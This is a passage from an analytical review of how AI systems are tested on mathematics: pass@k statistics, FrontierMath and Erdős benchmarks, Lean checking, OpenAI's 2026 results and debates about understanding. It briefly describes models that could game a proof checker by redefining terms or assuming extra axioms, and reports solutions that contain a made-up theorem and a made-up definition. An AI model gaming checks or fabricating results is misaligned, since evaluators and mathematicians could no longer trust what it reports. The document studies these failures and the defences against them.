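The cost per correct solution from a direct query fell from $23 in June to $5 in October, although the problems were different. First Proof still raises the concern that access to computing could become a barrier to basic research. Running ProofCouncil on ten problems every week at the October price would cost a department about $98,000 a year, which some departments could easily afford but many could not.

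### Costs that leave out the failures

Published costs often use different denominators. *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, gives examples from PutnamBench, a set of 672 formalised contest problems. The developers of one system, Goedel-Architect, reported the total cost of a campaign, $985.67 in one case. Another system's developers reported the cost per solved problem for their first three results. The Goedel-Architect campaign cost $1.47 per problem attempted and, since it solved 88.8% of them, $1.65 per problem solved.

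That difference is small because Goedel-Architect rarely failed, but it could be very large for open problems. In August 2026 OpenAI announced results on ten open problems and said each cost less than $2,000. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out on his blog that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

In October, OpenAI did disclose how many problems it had attempted. Liu reports that its 372 families of results came from about 4,000 problems, or roughly one for every 11 attempted, and that about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release. If the August problems had the same success rate and every attempt cost $2,000, each result would have cost more than $21,000, including failed attempts.

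### The chance of at least one success

ProofCouncil cost $1,888 in October, enough to ask GPT-6 Astra all ten questions 52 times. First Proof gave each system only one attempt per question, so nobody knows how many problems GPT-6 Astra would have solved with 52 attempts at each.

The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is called pass@k. Suppose a model has made n attempts at a problem, of which c were correct, and somebody picks k of those attempts at random. Write C(n,k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. Of the C(n,k) possible selections, C(n−c,k) contain only failures, so the share with at least one success is

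pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

With ten attempts and two successes, pass@1 is 1 − 8/10 = 0.20. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 56 of them include only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. *Riemann-Bench* uses this estimator on its 100 runs per problem and credits it to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues.

A simpler calculation would treat the success rate as exactly 20% and give 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67. That is the right value if the true rate is 20%. But researchers don't know the true rate, and another ten attempts might have produced one success or three. Averaged over all possible results of ten attempts at a true rate of 20%, the estimator gives 0.67 and the simpler calculation only 0.59.

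A benchmark's pass@k is an average over its problems, so two models with the same pass@1 can have very different results after more attempts. Suppose one model always solves the same 30 of 100 problems and never solves the others, while a second has a 30% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 30%. After 32 attempts at each problem, the first model will still have solved only 30, while the second will almost certainly have solved all 100.

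### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5

In October 2025, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 thirty-two times on the 290 private problems in FrontierMath's original Tiers 1–3 to see which of these two patterns it matched more closely.

| Attempts per problem | Solved at least once | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 |

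Each doubling of GPT-5's attempts added about one point less than the doubling before. Extending that pattern gives another half a point at 64 attempts and nothing after that, so Epoch AI predicted a ceiling just below 50%. Earlier experiments on other benchmarks had suggested that every doubling adds about the same number of points. At a constant 5.4 points per doubling, GPT-5 would have solved every problem after roughly 9,000 attempts.

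As a check, it gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and none succeeded. Given what the 2026 audit found, several of the ten probably had wrong stored answers, so more attempts would not have helped with those. Because of a bug, the 32 runs also used GPT-5's medium reasoning setting instead of high, so the real ceiling may have been a few points higher.

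ChatGPT Agent, another OpenAI system, solved 27% of the problems with one attempt, slightly less than GPT-5, but 49% with 16 attempts, compared with 45% for GPT-5. Which of the two is better therefore depends on how many attempts the user can pay for. ChatGPT Agent also solved 14 problems that no other system had solved. Epoch AI thinks this is probably because it was the only system with web search, and some FrontierMath problems require adapting obscure results.

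Between them, the models had already solved 57% of the problems. Epoch AI added seven percentage points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and six for everything else, for a combined ceiling of 70%. It attributed another 10% to errors in the benchmark and concluded that about 20% of the problems were beyond the models of the time. Given the audit's results, faulty problems alone could account for all of the remaining 30%.

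### Later models and the forecast

GPT-5.4 Pro passed GPT-5's predicted ceiling in one attempt. It scored 50% on the same version of Tiers 1–3, or about 145 problems, compared with the 134 that GPT-5 had solved in 32 attempts. This shows that such a ceiling is useful only for a short time, though it doesn't refute the prediction, which was about what GPT-5 could do with unlimited attempts.

Epoch AI also projected that the best model would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% was a record at the time, and in June Epoch AI replaced the benchmark version used in the projection.

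The study also suggested tracking which problems account for later gains. New models have become more reliable if they mainly solve problems that some earlier run had already solved, but they have gained a new ability if they solve problems that no earlier run had solved.

On Tier 4, newer models have both become more reliable and solved problems that no earlier model had. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 private problems in a single run. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18, but according to Epoch AI only one of those had never been solved before, so the gain was mostly in reliability. At that point, all models together had solved 20 problems. By September 2026, henry reports, AI had solved every problem in the corrected tier at least once. Corrections explain part of the increase, but at least 29 of the original private problems had needed none. Since only 20 problems had been solved earlier, at least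 nine of those 29 were newly solved, and more attempts by the older models might not have been enough to solve them.

### Rare success and reliable success

A correct answer to a FrontierMath problem in one of 32 attempts is still evidence of ability if the answer is hard to guess. Epoch AI argues that if a model can find the right ideas at all, its successors will probably find them more reliably.

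The study gives the example of a proof that needs ten steps and a model that gets each step right half the time. The model succeeds once in 1,024 attempts and would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of one success. A new model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 35% of attempts, so a problem that looked impossible becomes one that the model solves regularly. The older model would most likely have failed in all 132 of the attempts that Epoch AI made at its ten test problems, so those failures don't prove that the problems were out of reach.

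Real errors are probably less independent than this. A model may apply a definition wrongly on every attempt, and then neither more attempts nor slightly better steps will help much.

Reliability matters more to someone who wants to use the answer. GPT-5.4 solved 38% of Tier 4 problems at least once in ten runs, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved the same share in a single run. The single run is more useful to someone without the answer key, because ten runs may return ten different answers. Taking the most common answer can help, but this will usually miss a correct answer that appears only once.

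First Proof's single attempts can't show whether a system would solve a problem reliably or only occasionally. For example, Astra solved the geodesic boundaries problem, but ProofCouncil failed on it, and so did Ansatz, which also used Astra on the third batch and had a longer time limit. Astra might solve that problem nine times in ten or one time in ten. If it had a 70% chance on every problem, its score would typically vary by about one and a half problems from one test to the next, so its seven out of ten could easily have been six or eight.

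The value of a rare success also depends on whether a computer or a person checks the attempts. *h1* reports that GPT-5.5 tried two PutnamBench problems in Lean eight times each. The checker accepted seven proofs of the first problem and one of the second. That one proof is as valid as any of the seven, and a computer rejected the failed attempts at almost no cost. If the eight attempts had been research proofs in ordinary prose that took 12 hours each to check, referees would have spent about 100 hours finding the one that worked.

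## Open problems and the time they stood unsolved

By 2026, benchmark makers were running out of problems with known answers that the best models could not solve. Open problems have no stored answer that could leak or be wrong, and a solution to one is new mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom argue that people ultimately want to know whether AI can advance a field, and that success on open problems measures this directly. The difficulty is checking a solution that nobody has seen before.

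Epoch AI uses computers to check attempts because having referees read every one would be too slow. A model has to find an object that a program can test in FrontierMath: Open Problems, and write a proof in Lean in FrontierMath Erdős.

### A verifier for each problem

A Hadamard matrix of order 668 is a square table of +1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. A computer can check a proposed table in a moment by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, but finding one is hard. There are 2 to the power 446,224 ways to fill in the table, too many to try them all.

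FrontierMath: Open Problems began in January 2026 with 14 problems, each with its own verifier. Some require a construction that works for every whole number, and no program can check every case. For these, Besiroglu and colleagues have the model submit an algorithm, and the verifier runs it on numbers that had no known construction and are too large for a brute-force search. Passing this test is strong evidence of a general solution, but not a proof.

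Contributors also rated how much a solution would matter. Epoch AI defines four levels:

| Level | What it means | Example from the first release |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | At least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have tried it | A better lower bound for a Ramsey number of "book" graphs |
| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy if this were their typical work | Certain surfaces with arbitrarily many singular points |
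| Major advance | A typical number theorist, say, would take note of a result in number theory | A polynomial whose roots have the symmetries of the Mathieu group M₂₃ |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any field would want to know about it | An algorithm that decides whether switching one crossing can untie a knot |

Most open problems don't fit this format, because they ask for a proof of a general statement. A verifier also can't confirm that an object doesn't exist. One of the problems amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, so if the conjecture is true, no model will ever get credit for that problem.

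In July 2026, when the benchmark grew to 50 problems, Besiroglu and colleagues removed the knot problem and one about surfaces because their verifiers could not reliably recognise correct solutions. In September they dropped another problem because the counterexample it asked for might be too large for its verifier to check.

### Brian and Larson's hypergraphs

The first solution that Epoch AI credited to AI came in March 2026, for a problem from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson. They had failed to solve it then and in several later attempts, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*.

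A hypergraph is a set of points together with some groups of those points. The problem is to find the largest number of points a hypergraph can have if every point is in some group and, whichever groups are chosen, at most n points are in exactly one of them. For n = 2, three points are possible. Take the points 1, 2 and 3 and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Choosing either group alone gives two such points, and choosing both also gives two, points 1 and 3, because point 2 is in both groups.

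Brian and Larson had a construction with kₙ points, where k₁ = 1 and

k(n) = ⌊n/2⌋ + k(⌊n/2⌋) + k(⌊(n+1)/2⌋)

The brackets mean rounding down. This gives 3 points for n = 2, 8 for n = 4 and 60 for n = 20. To solve the problem, a model had to supply a program that builds hypergraphs that beat these numbers by a constant factor, so one extra point would not be enough.

Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, and Brian confirmed it. He had wondered about the same approach himself, but it had seemed hard to work out. Epoch AI then gave six other models four attempts each, with these results from *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*:

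| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 of 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 of 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | 0 of 4 |

The three newer models succeeded in 5 of 12 attempts and the three older ones in none of 12. If all six were equally able, there would be about a 2% chance that all five successes would come from the newer models. A problem that Brian thought would take an expert one to three months went from apparently out of reach to fairly easy within about one generation of models. His estimate may still be right for human experts. It was towards the lower end of the collection's range, so the result is consistent with AI first solving the problems that would take experts less time.

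In later attempts, models from three companies also solved the problem in Epoch AI's own harness, so GPT-5.4 Pro's success probably did not depend on the people involved finding just the right prompts. One reader of the announcement had suspected that it did, and compared the model to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner.

More awkwardly, Epoch AI removed the problem in July for not being notable enough. Under its July definition, even a "moderately interesting" problem has to be ten years old, and this one was seven. In March, Epoch AI removed another problem for which AI had generated a solution, after deciding that no solution would be publishable in its own right. Besiroglu and colleagues had described the benchmark as essentially "a preregistration of the interestingness of a set of math problems". Both removals may have been correct,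 but a rating is less useful as a prediction if the raters can withdraw it after AI solves the problem.

### Who gets the credit

Solutions to two harder problems followed in August. Huang and colleagues found a polynomial for M₂₃, the last of the 26 sporadic simple groups for which nobody had one. The problem's contributor had rated a solution a major advance, two levels above the hypergraph problem. A day after recording that solution, Epoch AI marked the Hadamard problem as solved too. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a matrix of order 668 and matrices for every other missing order up to 2,000. In *New Hadamard matrices*, Nechita (2026) quotes him describing the work as "weekend fun" with two other people and Claude.

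| Problem | Added | Solved | First credited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypergraphs | January 2026 | March 2026 | AI |
| M₂₃ polynomial | January 2026 | August 2026 | Humans |
| Hadamard matrix of order 668 | February 2026 | August 2026 | AI, provisionally |

These results are hard to compare with human time estimates because the contributors had guessed how long the best-suited mathematician would need, while people and AI found the later solutions together. One of the M₂₃ authors said it would probably be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI contributions. In September, Epoch AI introduced the label "human + AI" for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI, and relabelled several earlier solutions. The Hadamard work may have taken only a weekend, but it involved three people and an AI system, and that figure excludes the time spent by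 everyone who had tried before.

### Sixty-eight conjectures in Lean

Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, used to criticise people for treating the site as a benchmark. The problems vary enormously in difficulty, and mathematicians had forgotten many of them until the site made them popular. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems on the site changed from "open" to "solved", but Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that some changed only because people rediscovered or checked older solutions.

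For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom picked the 68 problems he considered the most interesting and difficult of the 652 Erdős problems still open. He chose only problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person found it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports his estimate that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

A model has to prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean, so a false conjecture is still a solvable task, unlike in a benchmark that asks for an object that may not exist. The checking works as follows:

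1. The testers keep a trusted copy of the conjecture that the model cannot change.
2. The model works offline in a separate environment and submits its proof.
3. A program called Comparator checks that the submission proves exactly the trusted statement, with the same definitions. A model could otherwise redefine "prime" so that the conjecture became trivial.
4. Comparator rejects any proof that assumes extra axioms or leaves a gap with Lean's placeholder for a missing step.
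5. Lean's core program then checks every step from the beginning.

The main drawback is the extra work of writing the proof in Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, the ordinary proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Most of those lines were needed because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the ordinary proof could cite. A model could therefore find a correct argument and still score zero because it ran out of money while formalising it.

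GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures (3%) on a budget of $300 and 72 hours per conjecture. Two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) settled none. Astra also found a third solution, but it cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom excluded it when they applied the $300 limit afterwards. Attempts had gone over the limit because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices and the testers had used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which are about half as high. Astra's failed attempts cost about $550 each at its actual prices.

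They also let Astra try again with larger budgets and different settings:

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Problem 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47–271 |
| Problem 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154–249 |
| Problem 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Problem 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra's two official successes were clearly not luck, because it solved those problems every time. It solved the other three less reliably. The benchmark run cost about $10,000 per solution, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each of the five conjectures it solved. Astra also made 172 complete attempts at 56 of the other conjectures and solved none of them.

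By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Adamczewski and Bloom. Many of the solutions came from a release by OpenAI earlier that month. The count shows how fast the list is shrinking, not how well any one model performs. On the whole website, the 111 status changes before September 2025 came at five or six a month. Bloom's much shorter and harder list has lost problems at about the same rate or faster.

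djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, calls frontier AI systems "superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems", pointing to dozens of problems solved within a few months by AI alone or by people with a lot of AI help. The pace on Bloom's list supports this. A score of 3% sounds low, but until August nobody had solved any of these problems, some of which mathematicians had studied for decades.

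### OpenAI's 372 results and the Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 it had attempted. According to Leech and colleagues, the company considered 63% of the 372 fully solved (about 234 problems, or 6% of those attempted) and had settled special cases of another 27%. Only 78 results were counterexamples, and most were general proofs or disproofs. This is evidence against the idea that AI succeeds mainly where it can search for one suitable object.

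About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement matches what mathematicians meant. Four days after the release, nobody had done this for the whole collection. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Another result, on whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions, relied on two unconfirmed results from the same release.

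The most surprising result may have been about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some well-understood ones, the zeros are complex numbers with a real part between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that their real parts are all exactly 1/2. Nobody had been able to exclude zeros from a strip of fixed width. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. The proof is 199 pages long, but the formal statement is only nine lines, so it is easy to check that the model proved the right thing.

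On 20 November, Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. He posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). The step from 7/8 to 1/2 took 45 days and greatly improves what mathematicians can prove about primes. Up to smaller factors, October's result allows an error of about 10¹⁴ in the predicted number of primes below 10¹⁶, and the Riemann hypothesis reduces this to about 10⁸.

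### Tao's objections

Lean can establish that these proofs are correct, but not how often AI finds such proofs or how much help it needs. In his 2026 lecture, Tao raised four objections to evidence from announced successes, and Adamczewski and Bloom added a fifth, the lack of comparisons between models. OpenAI's release answers some of them in part:

| Objection | OpenAI's October release | FrontierMath Erdős |
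|---|---|---|
| Failures go unreported | Total number of attempts given | Results for all 68 conjectures |
| Costs are undisclosed | Rough average computing per result | $300 limit, with the cost of each solution |
| People may have helped | Almost all from one prompt, but only ten prompts published | No human guidance |
| The solution may draw on existing work | Experts must judge each case | No known complete solution, but a small change to a known method may be enough |
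| Nobody compares models | One unreleased model | Five models on the same conjectures |

The entry about OpenAI's single prompt is the company's own account, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The cost figure also leaves out some of the most important work. OpenAI says its result on the zeta function did not come from the standard procedure, so it probably took far more computing than average.

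People can also help a model by choosing the question. After OpenAI announced ten results in August, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable both proved one of them in ordinary chats, according to a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The result was that some groups are nonsofic, meaning that finite permutations cannot approximate them. The users already knew that AI could solve the problem and that such groups exist. Without that knowledge, they might have spent the same money on a hundred other problems and found nothing. A fixed test removes this advantage because the model has to try every problem on the list.

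The same concerns apply to the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is valid regardless of who found it, but a mathematician and an AI system worked on it together, and one success doesn't establish a success rate.

### How the choice of problems changes the success rate

Even an honestly reported success rate depends on the choice of problems. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* avoids this by sampling 200 conjectures at random. Its models settled about 105 of them, according to the models' own check.

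| Problems | How they were chosen | Share settled |
|---|---|---|
| 200 conjectures from recent papers | At random | about 53% |
| OpenAI's problems | By OpenAI | about 6% fully solved |
| 68 Erdős conjectures | By Bloom, for interest and difficulty | 3% |

The models, budgets and standards of checking all differed, so the table is weak evidence of which model is best. But a seventeenfold difference is so large that the choice of problems must explain much of it. A typical conjecture in a recent paper may be one its authors noted in passing and never seriously tried to prove.

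Because the 200 conjectures were sampled at random, the result can be generalised to similar papers, unlike results from Bloom's list. The margin of error is about seven percentage points, so those models should be able to resolve roughly half of the conjectures in such papers. The true share is lower if the models missed errors in their own proofs, or if many of the counterexamples used loopholes in the wording. A random sample of conjectures that experts had restated carefully and that Lean could check would be better than either test, though more expensive.

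Another way to avoid picking problems that favor today's models is to use lists that mathematicians drew up before AI could solve anything on them. METR's *Q* (2026), a note on how much AI has accelerated discovery, counts solutions from five such lists, including Hilbert's problems, the Millennium Prize Problems and Ben Green's 100 open problems. By mid-August, AI had helped solve all or part of three problems in 2026: the Jacobian conjecture, one of Green's problems and half of another. The Riemann hypothesis, which was on three of the lists, has since joined them. METR calls the count a crude measure.

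### Age and attention

News reports often describe an open problem by its age. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859, so it had been open for 167 years by 2026. Problem 1 on Bloom's list dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and is probably the oldest of his problems still open in 2026.

Problem 1 is about sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. The powers of 2 have this property. For example, the 16 subsets of {1, 2, 4, 8}, including the empty one, have 16 different sums. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also works, and its largest number is 7 rather than 8. Erdős asked whether the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best known examples had brought the fraction down to about 0.22, and Astra proved that it can be as small as anyone likes. One of its successful attempts took 27 hours.

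Astra solved Problem 1, which had been open for 95 years, in two of its four attempts, but it solved dozens of newer problems on the same list in none of them. This suggests that a problem's age is not a good measure of its difficulty for AI.

A problem's age shows how long people could have worked on it, but not how much work they did. The Riemann hypothesis was very famous, but in August Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* described it as so unapproachable that most serious mathematicians would never try to solve it. Many of the obscure Erdős problems went unsolved for decades because hardly anyone remembered them.

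Suppose two people have seriously tried to solve an open problem from 1960, while 50 have tried to solve one from 2016. If every attempt at a given problem has the same chance of success, and all values of that chance are equally likely before the first attempt, then after m failures the next attempt has a 1/(m + 2) chance of succeeding. That is 1/4 for the older problem and 1/52 for the newer one.

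| | Age in 2026 | Failed attempts | Chance for the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older problem | 66 years | 2 | 1 in 4 |
| Younger problem | 10 years | 50 | 1 in 52 |

By this calculation, the younger problem looks much harder, although it is less than a sixth as old as the other. The exact chances mean little because real attempts differ in length and quality, but the example shows why Epoch AI asks its contributors how many mathematicians have made serious attempts.

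Historical averages of problem age have further biases. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* covers how long well-known conjectures took to resolve, and includes the caveat that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if it was eventually solved. Especially hard conjectures may also be more famous. A list of remembered problems is therefore a poor guide to how long an ordinary conjecture stays open, or to which ones AI will settle soon.

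Failed AI attempts are easier to count than human ones, and testers can record what each one cost. Astra's 172 failures give a 95% upper limit of about 1.7% on its chance of success per attempt, assuming that chance was the same for all 56 conjectures. The limit applies only to Astra with those budgets. By the end of October, others had solved at least five of the 56.

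## What the results say about mathematical understanding

By autumn 2026, AI systems could prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. It is harder to say whether they understand mathematics, partly because "understanding" covers several abilities and the tests measure some of them much better than others.

### Four abilities

The sums of the first few odd numbers are squares: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. Anyone who assumes that this pattern continues, without proving it, can find that the first 100 odd numbers add up to 10,000.

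The claim that the first n odd numbers add up to n² has a short proof. If it holds for n, adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1, which equals (n + 1)², so it also holds for n + 1. A reader can check every step and still wonder what odd numbers have to do with squares.

A picture explains why the first n odd numbers add up to n². Adding an L-shaped layer of three tiles to a single tile makes a 2 × 2 square, adding a layer of five makes a 3 × 3 square, and so on. Each layer needs two more tiles than the one before. The picture also helps with new questions. For example, 7 + 9 + 11 is a 6 × 6 square with a 3 × 3 corner missing, so it equals 27.

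The fourth ability is *choosing questions and concepts*, such as asking which numbers of tiles can form a triangle and giving those numbers a name.

| Test | Finding an answer | Proving a claim | Explaining | Choosing questions and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–4, Riemann-Bench | Yes | No | No | No |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | Yes, as an object or algorithm | No | No | No |
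| FrontierMath Erdős | Only whether the claim is true | Yes, in Lean | No | No |
| First Proof, second batch | On some problems | Yes | Referees commented, but it could not fail a correct proof | No |
| First Proof, third batch | On some problems | Yes | Separate score | No |

The First Proof organisers acknowledge the gap in the last column. They consider finding new conjectures and the right definitions at least as important as proving things, but they have no concrete proposals yet for experiments to measure whether AI can do this. In their paper on the first batch, Abouzaid and colleagues give the Poincaré conjecture as an example. Grigori Perelman proved it, but only after William Thurston had developed a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a process for changing their shape. A test that supplied this framework and asked for a proof would measure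 only the equivalent of Perelman's part.

Problem 9 of the second batch tested the choice of concepts a little. It asked for a "combinatorial interpretation" of certain numbers, a family of objects that the numbers count. Many families have the right size, so the solver has to pick one. Referees thought ProofCouncil's choice was the nicest among the AI systems. They found it simpler than the human authors' choice but more contrived. The UCLA system combined a permutation and a partition that had no real connection, and OpenAI's entry used an extra number that made its version slightly unnatural. All three received the same grade, minor revisions, although a combinatorialist would probably care a lot about these differences.

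### Proofs that surprised the experts

The best evidence of understanding in the second batch is ProofCouncil's proof for Problem 5, on the random heat equation. The equation describes something like the temperature along a rod under constant random disturbance, with an extra push whenever the temperature is exactly zero. The question is whether the rod can settle into more than one long-run pattern. The push is so abrupt that the classical methods fail.

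The human authors' method compares solutions over infinitely long times. ProofCouncil instead treated the push as a small change to the simpler equation without it, whose long-run behaviour mathematicians already understand. To control the size of this change, it used the stochastic sewing lemma, a recent tool that the human authors had also needed but had used differently. It showed that any event with probability zero in the simpler equation's long-run pattern also has probability zero in the full equation after any finite time. The answer then follows by a classical argument. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the proof impressed the referees.

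Nobody had published this proof, so ProofCouncil could not have copied it. The same is true of solutions to open problems. A lucky guess can earn a point on FrontierMath, but it is not enough for a proof, in which every step has to be correct.

Some mathematicians described the results that OpenAI released in October 2026 as they would describe a gifted colleague's work. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects comments written within about three days of the release. Roman Sauer called the solutions to two very different problems "deeply creative". He recognised that both used a favourite trick of his, which replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of systems that evolve over time.

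In Sauer's example, the creativity of OpenAI's model lay in recombining known ideas. The trick came from Sauer's published work with Sabine Braun, which Hannah Alpert had extended, but the model applied it to two problems where Sauer did not expect it to be relevant. Seeing that a method applies somewhere unexpected is a large part of what mathematicians mean by insight.

Experts can also disagree about a single proof. Leech and colleagues quote one reader who saw "nothing much" original in the proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) classifies the same proof as a new combination of methods, leaning towards new.

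Xie surveyed 38 of the release's 372 groups of results to identify the devices that make each proof work. Some appear to be new, but a recurring pattern was the use of an established method in a new setting. For example, the proof that Thompson's group F, a much-studied algebraic object, is not "amenable" uses a 1983 theorem about functions that move every point by at least some fixed distance. Xie found no new foundational theory comparable to motives or perfectoid spaces, two frameworks that reshaped how mathematicians study equations.

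AI did the initial readings for this survey, and Xie calls the judgments of novelty provisional. The absence of a new theory is also weak evidence about what the model could do, because OpenAI had asked it to solve problems rather than reorganise a field.

Xie also reports reusing one of the devices, a lemma from the OpenAI model's proof that a certain task needs very many gates in any circuit with three layers. Xie used the lemma to extend the result to circuits with any fixed number of layers. If the extension holds up, at least one AI proof contained an idea that was useful beyond its original problem.

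### Thurston's standard

Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, wrote that "the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. By this standard, a correct proof is unfinished until someone learns from it.

Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, builds on this to argue that benchmarks of proofs measure the wrong thing. Bessis is a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, and he wrote the essay between the first two First Proof batches. His argument runs roughly as follows:

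1. Mathematicians create much of their value by inventing concepts, but they give jobs and prizes for theorems.
2. This worked because people find hard theorems so difficult that they usually have to invent a concept first. A hard theorem was therefore good evidence of a new idea.
3. AI can prove theorems without inventing concepts.
4. A theorem from an AI system is therefore much weaker evidence of a new idea, and so is a high score on a test of proofs.

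He supports the first two steps with an example from his own career. He is known for solving a conjecture about groups of symmetries, but he thinks his real achievement was a definition in an earlier preprint that he never submitted to a journal. Once he had the right definitions, the main theorem of that preprint was easy to prove.

Bessis also quotes the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, who said that finding a name for one new kind of object took several months or perhaps a year, and finding the correct definition took another two or three years. Scholze considered the proofs by far the easier part. If a benchmark gave an AI system his definitions and asked for the proofs, the human solve time would leave out most of his work.

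The third step of the argument is the weakest. Xie's survey suggests that AI proofs sometimes introduce new devices, though a device inside a proof is usually smaller than a concept that organises a field. Bessis would need to show that AI proofs contain fewer new concepts than human proofs of equally hard theorems, and nobody seems to have measured this.

Parts of his essay are also out of date. He described several "oceans" separating the lemmas in the first batch from Fields Medal work. By October, Leech and colleagues thought at least three of OpenAI's claimed results were at that level. In the essay, he also imagined an AI company spending billions of dollars to prove the Riemann hypothesis in two million lines of Lean, though he didn't expect exactly this to happen. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean.

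This makes Bessis's other concern more pressing. A Lean proof settles whether a theorem is true, but other mathematicians may not be able to build on it. His example is the company Math Inc's 200,000-line formalisation of the work on sphere packing that won Maryna Viazovska a Fields Medal. People who maintain Lean's shared library of mathematics were unhappy with it because it lacked general definitions and parts that others could reuse.

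Tao makes a similar point without claiming that AI proofs lack ideas. He divides problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, communicating it, having other mathematicians absorb it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. He expects AI to speed up the first two so much that proofs will appear faster than mathematicians can absorb them. Nearly all tests of AI in mathematics cover only the first two stages.

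Some mathematicians reacted to the October release in the same way. Nicholas Williams wrote for Proofs and Prompts that the end goal "must always be human understanding", and that mathematicians also have to work out which conjectures are good. Henry Wilton, after a quick look, thought the quality of the write-ups varied wildly and expected reading them to take months. Scott Aaronson, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026), had already declared human mathematicians "forevermore dethroned", but only as the main provers of theorems, which is compatible with everything Thurston said.

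### What bothered the referees

AI solutions in the second batch often skimmed over the hard steps, as OpenAI's entry did on Payne and Wang's matroid problem, but they also explained easy ones in needless detail. One solution to Problem 9 gave the reason "because (d-1)-b=d-b-1". Solutions to Problem 1 proved statements that no mathematician would have bothered to prove.

Two solutions contained made-up material. OpenAI's entry on Guth's problem included a nonexistent theorem that, a referee noted, "exactly matches the theorem it was asked to prove". On Problem 10, Momus made up a definition of the central concept and cited a paper older than the general definition.

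Some correct proofs still gave readers little insight. OpenAI's proof for Greene and McCoy's tree problem, for example, had its "conceptual underpinnings stripped out". Greene and McCoy's own summary gives the kind of plan a reader would want, which is to show that either the exceptional point is irreducible or the tree has an end point of weight 1. Such an end point is always irreducible, because a vector of squared length 1 is too short to be the sum of two nonzero vectors whose product is 0 or more. The plan explains what each lemma is for. Without it, a reader can check the lemmas but may not remember the proof a week later.

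References were a problem throughout. Referees flagged missing or wrong references in at least 24 of the 39 solutions in the second batch, counting the theorem wrongly attributed to Guth. For the two systems that took part in both batches, the figures have improved:

| System | Second batch: no reference problem flagged | Third batch: adequate citations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model alone | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
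| ProofCouncil | 3 of 9 | 7 of 10 |

The two columns are only roughly comparable, because the third batch had different problems and a formal score for attribution. First Proof describes the citations as much better than before, but the exposition as generally weak.

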